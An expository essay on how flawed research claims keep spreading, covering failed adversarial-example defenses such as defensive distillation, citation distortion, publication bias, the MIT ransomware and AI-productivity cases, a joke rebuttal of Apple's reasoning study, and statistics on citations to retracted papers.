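### Why the original figures survive

Defensive distillation is a training method meant to make a classifier harder to fool, but it later failed as a defense. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on May 24, 2016.

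Carlini and Wagner published *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) about seven weeks later. Against defensive distillation, the original kind of attack succeeded 0.45% of the time, and their adapted version succeeded 96.4% of the time. The adapted attack succeeded 86% of the time against a network with no defense. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for the defended network, but they found no sign that the defense helped.

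That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense still stopped two existing kinds of attack, including the one in the original tests. This did not contradict the failure, because nobody had adapted either attack to the defense. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) proposed a revised version to address the limitations. By 2019, Papernot had co-authored the guide that warns against relying on fixed tests.

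Specialists thus learned of the failure quickly, and one of the defense's inventors helped write better standards. But Papernot and colleagues last revised the arXiv version of *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* in March 2016, before the re-test, and its abstract still gives the figure of less than 0.5%. The Astrophysics Data System, a library database that also covers computer science preprints, repeats that abstract without noting the failure.

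Conferences have few ways to fix this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no system for attaching corrections. Conferences cannot make authors withdraw accepted work, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even after acknowledging a mistake. ICLR allows public comments, but few readers see them. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some of their evidence is anecdotal, and several of them wrote critiques that the paper discusses. They propose a conference track for refutations, in which reviewers would check a critique as they would any other paper.

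Sabre, a defense published at a security conference, also failed when it was tested again. Its developers responded to the first re-test with new code containing a component that the paper had not described. Carlini broke that version too, then waited six weeks for details of a further fix, which the program chairs could not help him obtain. When the developers supplied a third version, it also failed. A preprint and a blog post describe these events, but neither is attached to the conference paper.

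Papers on failed defenses seem to be retracted rarely, although there is no reliable count. Retraction would not always be the right remedy. Sabre's figures came from faulty code, which is a conventional reason to retract a paper, but the original measurement of defensive distillation may have been accurate. In that case, a prominent link from the old paper to the re-test would warn readers without implying that the original measurement was wrong.

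Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claims 99% accuracy under attack and a re-test reduces it to 80%, later authors who compare their own defense with that paper's should report 80%, because "The original result is wrong." *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes its own re-tests of published defenses as harder than any test the defenses originally faced, and therefore "not a correction of the original papers". The two positions differ mainly over what the original papers claimed, since the old figure stands only if the claim was limited to a particular list of attacks.

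Authors can follow the guideline only if someone has re-tested the defense and they know about it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one re-evaluation paper for every ten defense papers on arXiv. One re-evaluation can cover a dozen defenses, so the share of defenses that were never re-tested could be much lower than nine in ten. But re-testing is slow. For the 2018 study, the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them. Better code sharing has since reduced some of that work.

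Corrections sometimes reach a wider audience. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces the 2018 results under a heading that says seven of the nine defenses do not work. This slightly overstates the finding, since one of the seven failed only partly, but students who read it will not learn the defenses' original figures as fact.

There seems to be no good count of how often researchers go on citing a failed defense as if it worked, even for defensive distillation. In a related case, Schaeffer and colleagues report that a critique of a well-known paper on why image classifiers are so easy to fool had only 2% as many citations as the paper itself. That paper did not propose a defense, however, and authors can know about a critique without citing it.

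For defensive distillation, too, a total of citations since July 2016 would not show how many repeat the 0.5% figure as current. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, for example, cite defensive distillation as one of a series of defenses that attackers later overcame. Somebody would have to read the sentence around each citation to tell the two kinds apart.

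## How a claim gains authority as it is repeated

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines how one medical claim came to seem so well supported. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or as established fact. Greenberg, a neurologist, read the sentence around every citation for the claim. This is slow work, and nobody appears to have done it for a claim in AI safety.

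### One claim in 242 papers

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and found 766 papers that might mention the belief, of which 242 discussed the relevant molecules. He copied out every statement of the belief in those 242 papers and all 675 citations offered in its support, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He then sorted the papers by whether they contained primary data, meaning experimental evidence on whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle. Papers without primary data were mainly reviews and experiments on animals or cells. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

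The result was a network, with papers as points and citations as arrows between them. Greenberg found three kinds of distortion in it, which he called citation bias, amplification and invention.

Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the ten papers with primary data, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. All four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none reported how many muscle fibers were affected. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers.

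Two of the six unfavorable papers came from the same laboratory as the four favorable ones, and its researchers never cited one of them again, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the neglect.

Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths, or chains of citations from one paper to another, rose 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. If three reviews each cite the same two experiments, a new paper that cites all three reviews adds six two-step paths and no evidence. The number of paths therefore measures how densely connected the literature was, and is a poor guide to how many people believed the claim. The paths do show how much depended on a few papers, since 95% of all paths ran through four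 reviews by one research group.

Invention covers several ways of creating a fact by citing something that does not establish it. One paper had proposed that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper dropped the "may" and cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations used to support this claim about timing, nine led to papers that did not address timing. Other researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three papers cited this result as confirmation of the belief. Some authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made claims without published methods look peer reviewed.

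To test how much the neglect mattered, Greenberg built a simulated version of the network in which every paper that supported the belief also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. He ranked papers with a method similar to one search engines use to find authoritative web pages. In the real network, the ten most authoritative papers all favored the belief. In the simulated network, five of the six neglected papers also gained authority.

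Greenberg also found these distortions in grant proposals. He obtained nine that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained citation bias or invention. One justified its focus on beta amyloid by stating as fact that the protein accumulates early, but one of the two papers it cited presented this as a hypothesis and the other as only likely.

This can happen without dishonesty. The reviews did not mention the unfavorable papers, so many authors may never have heard of them. Greenberg suggests that the belief was an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over their own evidence.

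His study also has limits. He did not test the belief experimentally. Deciding whether a sentence supports a claim takes judgment, and some readers might accept "a few fibers" as partial confirmation. He also chose a belief that was already popular, so the study can't show how often unpopular or sound claims are distorted in the same ways.

The terms still apply easily to AI defenses. The primary data are the developers' own tests and any re-tests. A survey that repeats the developers' figure without running a test amplifies it, and a survey that omits a published re-test adds to citation bias. If a paper reports only that a defense stopped 98% of a chosen set of attacks, an author who cites it as showing that the defense "prevents attacks" has invented a fact in Greenberg's sense.

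### A model of how false claims become accepted

Publishing a false result does little harm if everyone ignores it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* therefore treats canonization, when a finding becomes part of what a field accepts as true, as possibly the most important step at which science can go wrong. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modeled that step mathematically in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*.

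In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim. Each result is either positive, supporting the claim, or negative, and the researchers may or may not publish it. Readers see only the published results. They start with some level of belief in the claim and revise it after each publication until it crosses one of two thresholds. They accept the claim as fact if their belief rises above the upper threshold and reject it if their belief falls below the lower one. The values below come from one of the paper's illustrations.

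| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Readers' initial belief that the claim is true | 10% |
| α | Chance that a test of a false claim comes out positive | 20% |
| β | Chance that a test of a true claim comes out negative | 40% |
| ρ₁ | Chance that researchers publish a positive result | 100% |
| ρ₀ | Chance that researchers publish a negative result | 10% |

Readers update their belief in a claim using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A positive result has probability 1 − β = 0.6 if the claim is true and α = 0.2 if it is false, so each published positive triples the odds that the claim is true. A negative result has probability β = 0.4 if the claim is true and 1 − α = 0.8 if it is false, so each published negative halves those odds.

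This would be the right way to update if researchers published every result. The model's readers wrongly assume that they do.

Suppose the claim is false and 25 teams test it. On average, five get a false positive and publish it. The other 20 get a negative result, and two of them publish. Readers see seven papers, five in favor and two against. The table shows how their belief in the claim changes as the papers appear in one possible order, and compares it with the belief of a reader who knows how many negative results went unpublished.

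| Published result | Belief of a reader who assumes everything is published | Belief of a reader who allows for missing results |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| Positive | 25% | 13% |
| Negative | 14% | 3% |
| Positive | 33% | 4% |
| Positive | 60% | 5% |
| Negative | 43% | 1% |
| Positive | 69% | 2% |
| Positive | 87% | 2% |

The better-informed reader reasons that about 94% of published results would be positive if the claim were true, and about 71% even if it were false. A positive paper therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.3. A negative paper would be much rarer if the claim were true, so it cuts the odds by more than three quarters. If all 25 teams had published, even the first reader's belief would have fallen below 0.01%.

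With these values, belief in a false claim tends to rise with each publication unless researchers publish at least about 40% of their negative results. Nissen and colleagues found that requiring more evidence before accepting a claim can make readers more likely to accept a false one when tests often give false positives and few negative results are published. If the published results favor the false claim on average, reading more of them removes the chance that a couple of early negative papers will lead readers to reject it. In the model, readers nearly always accept true claims.

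A 10% publication rate for negative results has a precedent in medicine. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published only three as negative and another five as positive.

Parts of the model fit AI defenses well. Readers rarely know how many defenses a team tried and abandoned before it found one that seemed to work. Nissen and colleagues also consider a case where the real false positive rate is 25% but readers believe it is 5%. False claims can then win acceptance even when researchers publish every negative result. Fixed tests create much the same problem. In a hypothetical case where a weak defense would pass a fixed test 80% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time, a pass should multiply the odds that the defense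 is strong by less than 1.2. Many readers probably give it far more weight.

Other parts of the model fit badly. It assumes a series of equally reliable tests of one claim, but most defenses get one evaluation from their inventors and perhaps one re-test. The two are also far from equal, because a single successful attack can refute a defense. Publication bias can also favor refutations, since re-testers have less to publish when a defense holds. Nissen and colleagues tried a version of the model in which negative results become easier to publish as belief in the claim grows, and readers accepted far fewer false claims. This version may describe famous defenses fairly well, but obscure ones are more likely to drop out of use without being refuted.

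In the model, readers also see every published paper and count each test once. Real readers don't see every paper, so for most of them a re-test that nobody cites is much like one that nobody published. They may also count five articles that repeat one test as five pieces of evidence instead of one.

### The ransomware figure

The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks spread mostly outside the scholarly literature, through articles and blog posts, but it still went through several of the changes Greenberg described. The first was in the working paper itself, dated April 10, 2025, where Siegel and colleagues counted attacks by gangs said to use AI but wrote in the executive summary that AI "drives" the attacks.

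The percentage has another problem, which readers could have found by checking one of the paper's tables. The table lists ten gangs, and their attacks in 2024 add up to 2,811, the paper's total for all recorded attacks. The 2,272 attacks attributed to users of AI are that total minus the attacks by two of the gangs, Play and Medusa. The 80.83% therefore seems to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by these ten, not of attacks by all gangs. The table's heading also describes all ten gangs as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

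The evidence that the eight gangs used AI is also thin. Siegel and colleagues give one reference beside each gang's name. Four are pages from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who led the criticism, wrote that these pages never mention AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the reference is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. That prediction isn't evidence that Akira used AI in 2024. Only the reference for FunkSec, a report by the security company Check Point, has a title describing the gang as already powered by AI, and FunkSec accounts for 74 of the 2,272 attacks. The paper also cites other sources, including a Microsoft blog post, in a longer list of AI-using attackers.

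The examples of AI-powered malware are no better. They include WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, and Emotet, which Beaumont says has not existed for many years.

The figure reached a wider audience about five months after the date on the paper. According to The Register's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, MIT's Sloan business school published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". In a September article, Sivesind described criminals as deploying AI systems able to run whole campaigns on their own. The same month, Rosenquist (2025) wrote in a syndicated security blog that criminals had adopted AI faster than anyone predicted, and directed readers to the paper on MIT's website. These writers took their count from the paper. A reader who came across all three pieces could easily have concluded that the figure was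 well established.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that companies investigating ransomware attacks keep finding familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that haven't been updated. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security expert, said he burst out laughing at the study's title.

Beaumont also reported a conflict of interest. The cover showed that two of the authors worked for Safe Security, but he wrote that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on the company's advisory board and that the paper did not disclose this. He added that Safe Security sells an AI product, which it promotes as developed with MIT, and was using the paper as evidence of the problem the product is supposed to solve.

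The second half of the paper recommends that companies defend themselves with AI, including automated estimates of their cyber risk. It supports this recommendation by citing a post on Safe Security's own website about how the company is "transforming" risk management. The 80% figure is not evidence that any defense works, but if most attacks really did depend on AI, the case for buying an AI defense would be much stronger. Researchers can also use such figures in an introduction to explain why their new defense matters. Referees may not check the number closely, since none of the experiments depend on it.

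Threat figures are also harder to check than defenses. Another team can download a defense and attack it, but confirming how many criminals used AI requires records that victims and investigators usually keep private. Beaumont could challenge the paper because he investigates such attacks for a living.

When MIT Sloan took the paper down, Techzine reported that a revised version was being prepared. It is unclear how many people have cited the figure since then. Counting citations to the paper would miss many of them, because a writer who found the figure in Sivesind's article or the MIT Sloan post may cite that source instead.

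### The MIT preprint

Economists extensively discussed Toner-Rodgers's preprint on AI and scientific discovery, and Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* lists The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the publications that covered the preprint.

Anyone who added up a column or followed the references could see the flaws in the ransomware paper. The preprint's readers had a harder task because they could not see the underlying data. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reports that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. It attributes his success partly to an academic culture at MIT that took honesty for granted and partly to the enormous demand for data about AI. It also reports that the department's professors have since discussed examining the raw data behind graduate students' papers.

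The first effective challenge came from outside economics. In January 2025, about two months after the preprint appeared, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised concerns with the MIT economists Acemoglu and Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. Economists were well placed to judge the statistics, but perhaps not to tell whether a materials laboratory could have produced such results.

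MIT dates its confidential review to early February, but did not tell the public until May 16. During those three months, people could still cite the preprint in good faith. On March 27, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, published a report on AI and work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* includes the report in its reading list on the case, but that does not show whether or how the report used the preprint. Confidential investigations protect people who may turn out to be innocent, but as these dates illustrate, a claim can keep spreading in the meantime.

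### The joke reply

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem before answering, failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, and a river crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Critics of AI took the results as proof that the models could not really reason.

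Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. Solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles were so long that the models might run out of room to write them. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the models were still marked as failing them. A footnote says that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, deserved to be first author but that arXiv's rules did not allow it.

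The reply spread widely online, and many people treated it as a serious rebuttal. Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of mistakes, The Decoder reports. One important mistake was the first version's assumption that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. This would make models run out of room at around seven disks, close to where Apple had seen them fail. Commenters pointed out that the models did not do this, and the corrected calculation put the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point of failure. The revised reply still kept its conclusion, arguing that the models were choosing to stop early.

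Other researchers used the reply in their own papers. The abstract of a third paper in the exchange called it "a compelling critique", as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025). *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) named the reply as the leading defense of the models, in a version dated about three months after Lawsen's explanation.

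But they also tested the reply's arguments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still began to fail at around eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answers was not the whole explanation. The reply was right about the river crossings. The model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat was large enough, although it struggled with some much smaller ones that had few possible solutions.

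Apple's researchers later revised their paper, removing the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusions, noting that most models already failed at river crossings with three pairs and that errors in the Tower of Hanoi came long before the models reached their output limit. The reply was a joke written mostly by an AI, but it identified a real error in the original study. It also contained a bad calculation, so readers needed to check each of its claims separately.

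*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen's account of realizing he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about the same quality as his satirical paper. Readers recognize such satire only if they expect serious papers to be better.

People misread joke papers long before language models could write them. Scientific American's *What Is “Ironic Science”?* describes a study by Ronagh and Souder, who found that researchers had cited many such papers as valid research, some of them in prestigious journals. One was a 2001 article that purported to show that prayer can help patients retroactively. It appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which traditionally includes spoofs.

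### Why the cases cannot give a rate

These cases are evidence that a vendor's figure can spread under a university's name without good support, that economists can discuss a study at length when its data may not exist, and that researchers can cite a joke as a serious argument. But the cases are famous because somebody exposed them, so they are of almost no use for estimating how often such things happen.

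Calculating a rate would require counting the sound papers in a larger group, such as all the working papers that security companies wrote with universities in 2025, or all the AI preprints that major newspapers covered. Nobody has done that count. The cases also leave out weak claims that no one has noticed, which may spread for longer. None of the three cases concerns a published AI defense, two involve the same university, and all drew far more attention than a typical preprint. More attention probably leads to more repetition and a better chance that an expert will look closely.

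To estimate a rate, a study would need to choose claims at random, before anyone knew which would fail, and follow all of them through later papers. Greenberg had to search 766 papers to trace one claim. Language models could now do some of this work. Tran and colleagues used them to extract references from thousands of comments to regulators. Someone would still have to check whether each citation supported the sentence that cited it.

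## What citation records show about retracted and predatory papers

Retraction notices are dated, so researchers can compare how other authors cited thousands of papers before and after retraction. But most of this research covers medicine and biology, and it applies only to papers that a journal formally retracted, which include few of the weak results in AI safety.

### Counting the citations

Researchers start by matching a list of retracted papers to an index of citations, usually by DOI. They then sort the citations by whether they appeared before or after the retraction. In some studies they also read the sentence around each citation to see whether it mentions the retraction. All of these steps introduce errors.

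Retraction databases and citation indexes are both incomplete, so studies that match them miss some papers and citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, looked up 62,735 retracted papers from the Retraction Watch database in an open citation index and could not find about 17% of them. The Retraction Watch database was also missing 3,205 papers that PubMed marks as retracted. Heibi and Peroni (2020), in *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles*, used an open index to analyze 615 works that cite one famous retracted paper, while another team using a commercial index had 1,153. The numbers differ partly because some publishers, including Elsevier, were not sharing their reference lists with the open index at the time.

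Publication delays make it hard to tell whether an author cited a paper before or after its retraction. At medical journals, the median time from submission to publication is 224 days by one estimate, so an author may finish an article before a retraction and appear to cite the paper after it. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) therefore counts a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the notice. This helps, but if a journal retracts a paper in December, a citation published in January still counts. Other researchers have used cutoffs of one month or six months, which makes percentages hard to compare across studies.

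Reading the citing sentences requires the full text of the citing articles, so Hsiao and Schneider used about two million articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Their software searched the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side of it for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr". It also searched the citing sentence for "error" and checked whether the article cited the retraction notice. Hsiao and Schneider then read every match and discarded false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms". Their result is probably a little too low, because the search would miss an author who called a study "discredited" without using any of the search words.

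### How often authors mention a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider found 13,252 sentences or table cells that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The share was 4.5% when they counted each pair of citing and cited papers only once. Most earlier studies they list had similar results, including one that found 4.15% among 4,917 citations.

Authors also cited the papers in much the same places after retraction as before, mostly in introductions and discussions, which suggests that retraction did little to change how authors used them. Even when authors mentioned the retraction, they were usually describing related work (63% of the 722 contexts) and seldom giving an example of bad science (9%).

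The other 94.6% did not necessarily rely on a false finding. Some authors may have known of the retraction without mentioning it, some cited the paper only as background, and some may have cited papers retracted only for plagiarism.

Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited retracted articles and judged the vast majority of the citations to be positive in tone. Their sample included only retracted articles with more than ten recent citations, so the result is weak evidence about typical retracted papers. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) reports that eight of the 15 retracted articles in that sample contained manipulated data or images, and that 83% of the citations to those eight were positive.

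Many authors who cite retracted papers probably never see the retraction notice. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of how six databases displayed 150 retracted papers. PubMed labeled all of them as retracted, and CINAHL, a database used mainly in nursing, labeled none.

Telling authors does not solve the problem either. Shepperd and Yousefi describe a trial in which researchers sent up to three emails about 88 articles that had cited retracted work. A year later, only nine of them had a published notification.

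### The Wakefield paper

The best-known exception is a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted it partly in 2004 and fully in 2010.

Heibi and Peroni studied citations of Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine and autism. They found that 7% of the works citing it in 2009 mentioned the retraction, compared with 32% in 2015 and 61% in 2017. The rise was uneven, since 25% of the citing works in 2006 mentioned the partial retraction. Suelzer and colleagues, who studied 1,153 citing works, found higher shares of 38.2% for 2005 to 2010 and 71.7% for 2011 to 2018, partly because they also counted mentions in reference lists.

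These figures understate how many authors knew the paper was wrong. In 2015, when only about a third of citing works mentioned the retraction, 56% of the individual citations were negative and the rest were neutral. An author can warn readers that the vaccine claim is false without using the word "retraction", and a search for that word will miss the warning.

The Wakefield paper is a poor guide to ordinary retractions because the public controversy made its retraction hard for anyone in the field to miss. Hsiao and Schneider report a similar pattern for two other notorious papers, both on Covid-19, where 95 of 200 citations (47.5%) acknowledged the retraction. Publicity probably matters much more than the formal notice in getting a retraction acknowledged.

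### How far citations fall

Most papers receive fewer citations as they age, so a drop after retraction may have nothing to do with the retraction. Researchers account for this by comparing each retracted paper with similar unretracted papers.

*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,659 retracted papers with papers from the same journals that had similar citation histories. The typical retracted paper received half as many citations after retraction as before, while the typical comparison paper received 12% more over the same periods.

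Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with comparison papers by journal and year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. This ratio was 0.66 one year after the retraction year and 0.47 two years after, a fall of about 64% from the level before retraction. Citing authors do not seem to have lost interest gradually before the retraction, but publicity around that time may have contributed to the fall.

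Retraction seems to remove somewhat more than half of the citations a paper would otherwise have received, though the reduction varies with the reason for retraction. Shuai and colleagues found that the median ratio of citations after retraction to citations before it was 0.33 for papers with falsified or fabricated data and 0.5 for papers with honest errors. The ratio was 0.23 in misconduct cases that the news media had covered.

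A raw count can hide the fall in citations after retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of retracted papers on possible markers of disease, reports that 621 of 792 papers had at least one citation after retraction, and that 30% had more citations after it than before. The review treats the steady accumulation of citations as a sign that retraction was not associated with a reduction. But a running total cannot fall even when papers are cited less often, and many papers have little time to collect citations before they are retracted. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, journals retracted 55% of the papers within two years of publication.

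Suppose a journal retracts a paper after one year, when it has four citations. Over the next five years, the paper receives 15 more, while similar papers receive 30 each. Retraction has halved the paper's later citations, yet it still has almost four times as many from after the notice as from before.

Totals also mix different kinds of citation. A systematic review may cite a retracted trial to explain why it left the trial out, and research on misconduct has to cite the papers it discusses. A few papers can account for much of the total. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, the median retracted paper had two post-retraction citations, the mean was 6.2 and the maximum was 844.

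### Are famous papers easier to correct?

In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) tested the prediction that a false result is easier to correct when more people have heard it. The prediction came from a model of how rumors and diseases spread. In the model, a person starts out neutral, may learn a false claim from a neighbor, and may later learn of its retraction from another. People pass on news of a retraction only to those who already believe the claim, because nobody else has a reason to care. If few people have heard the claim, the news soon stops spreading and some believers never receive it. The model also implies that a delayed retraction can work better than an early one.

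Memon and colleagues compared 5,256 retracted papers with other papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly the same number of citations up to the retraction year. The most-cited papers lost the most citations. This is almost inevitable, because a paper that would have received 100 citations can lose more than one that would have received two.

The proportional loss is a better test, but the evidence from it is weaker. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a significantly larger share than papers with one to eight. Neither group differed significantly from the papers in between, and papers with no earlier citations did not fit the pattern. Highly cited papers also drew more attention online around the time of their retraction, as the model predicts.

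The finding is plausible and fits the Wakefield case, but popularity can still do harm, because a famous paper can lose most of its citations and still have more left than an obscure paper ever had. The results also do not show that journals should wait before retracting a paper. Memon and colleagues say the model is too simple to apply directly to real scientific communities.

### Indirect spread

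An author who never cites a retracted paper can still repeat its claims by citing someone who did. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of this, in which researchers found 161 citations to 35 papers that had described the methods or results of one retracted paper after its retraction. In 23 of the 161, the citing author relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a claim can keep spreading without the reference that would have led a careful reader to the retraction notice.

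Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, looked for indirect effects on a much larger scale. They matched 39,449 retracted papers to Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million publications. Papers that cited a retracted paper were at distance 1, papers that cited those were at distance 2, and so on up to distance 6. They included only citing papers published before 2014 so that they could follow each for ten years.

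Huang and colleagues measured the "harm" to each citing paper with this formula:

harm = 1 − (the paper's citations ÷ the mean citations of comparable papers)

Huang and colleagues compared each citing paper with papers from the same journal and field published within a year of it. For papers that cited a retracted paper directly, the median harm was 19% in the fourth year after publication and 40% in the tenth. For papers six citation steps away, it was already 47% in the fourth year. Huang and colleagues conclude that retracted papers do more damage to papers that cite them indirectly, where authors and publishers are less likely to notice.

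This measure does not track the spread of false claims, since nobody read the papers to see whether they repeated any. It also makes the typical paper look harmed, because a few papers in any journal receive far more citations than the rest and raise the mean. If nine papers have one citation each and a tenth has 91, the mean is ten and nine of the ten papers have a harm of 90%, whether or not they cited anything retracted. The papers at distance 6 may score worse simply because they are more like ordinary papers.

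Shuai and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing medians with medians. They took the earliest paper to cite each retracted paper, 1,889 in all, and matched each one to papers with similar citation histories. Both groups had a median of five citations after the retraction, so there was no sign of a penalty. This is stronger evidence than the harm scores, at least for direct citations. The result is partly bad news, because it also means that authors who build on a retracted paper face no visible penalty for it.

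Several research integrity tools use citation links to look for other bad papers by flagging articles that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well such a flag predicts later retractions, using 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023. He took the list of retractions known at the end of January 2024, recorded which papers cited anything on it, and then counted retractions from February 2024 to October 2026. He wrote down the design beforehand but did not register it with a third party.

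| | Papers | Retracted later | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited no retracted paper | 10,277,289 | 3,640 | 0.035% |
| Cited at least one | 218,561 | 683 | 0.31% |

Papers that cited retracted work were almost nine times as likely to be retracted later. This was partly because some journals retract many papers at once, and articles in those journals often cite one another. When Mohasel Arjomandi compared only papers from the same journal and year, the odds were still about three times as high.

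A citation to retracted work is useful evidence against a paper, but it isn't enough to identify a bad one. About 15.8% of the papers that journals later retracted had cited retracted work, compared with 2.1% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. Checking for such citations would therefore have missed 84% of the later retractions. Retraction is also so rare that more than 99% of the papers that cited retracted work were still unretracted at the end of the study. Journals later retracted nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. Many of the others were review articles, which cite so many papers that some are likely to be retracted.

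The association was strongest for papers that cited work from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. The results do not show that bad papers corrupted the papers that cited them. Weak papers may cluster because the same people produce them, and many citations in the study may date from before the retraction, when the citing author could not have known about it.

### Fake peer review and predatory journals

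Retraction records are a poor guide to predatory journals. A journal retracts a paper only after somebody investigates it, and a journal that did little checking before publication has little reason to investigate later. The retracted papers most like those in predatory journals are probably the ones retracted for fake peer review, since they were also presented as reviewed without a proper review.

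Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, compared 6,420 papers retracted over fake or doubtful peer review with 4,924 retracted for plagiarism or duplication. The papers with fake or doubtful review averaged 8.6 citations each, including citations from before retraction, and 19% had none. The plagiarized or duplicated papers averaged 28.8, and 9% had none. Age probably explains some of the difference, because many of the papers with fake or doubtful review appeared around 2021 and had less time to collect citations.

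Some of the papers that cited fake-review papers were themselves retracted, and fake peer review was the reason in 54% of the cases where the reason was known.

Shepperd and Yousefi's sample of retracted computer science papers included 16 made of nonsense, often randomly generated text. Those 16 had nine citations in total, while the other 104 papers had about 14 each. Readers evidently ignored most of the nonsense, though one review retracted partly for nonsensical content had seven citations, none of them self-citations.

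Readers don't necessarily ignore papers in predatory journals, even when no researcher cites them. Most of these papers presumably look like ordinary research, and some may be sound. A weak paper can also end up in a training corpus without being cited.

### Retractions in computer science

Computer science, the field closest to AI safety, uses retraction differently from medicine. Shepperd and Yousefi examined the Retraction Watch database as of May 2022, when it held 2,816 computer science records. They grouped the reasons for retraction, and a paper could have more than one.

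| Reason for retraction | Computer science | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no information given | 55.9% | 26.0% |
| Fake peer review | 20.3% | 5.4% |
| Randomly generated paper | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| Problem with results | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| Problem with data | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Problem with analysis | 1.0% | 3.1% |

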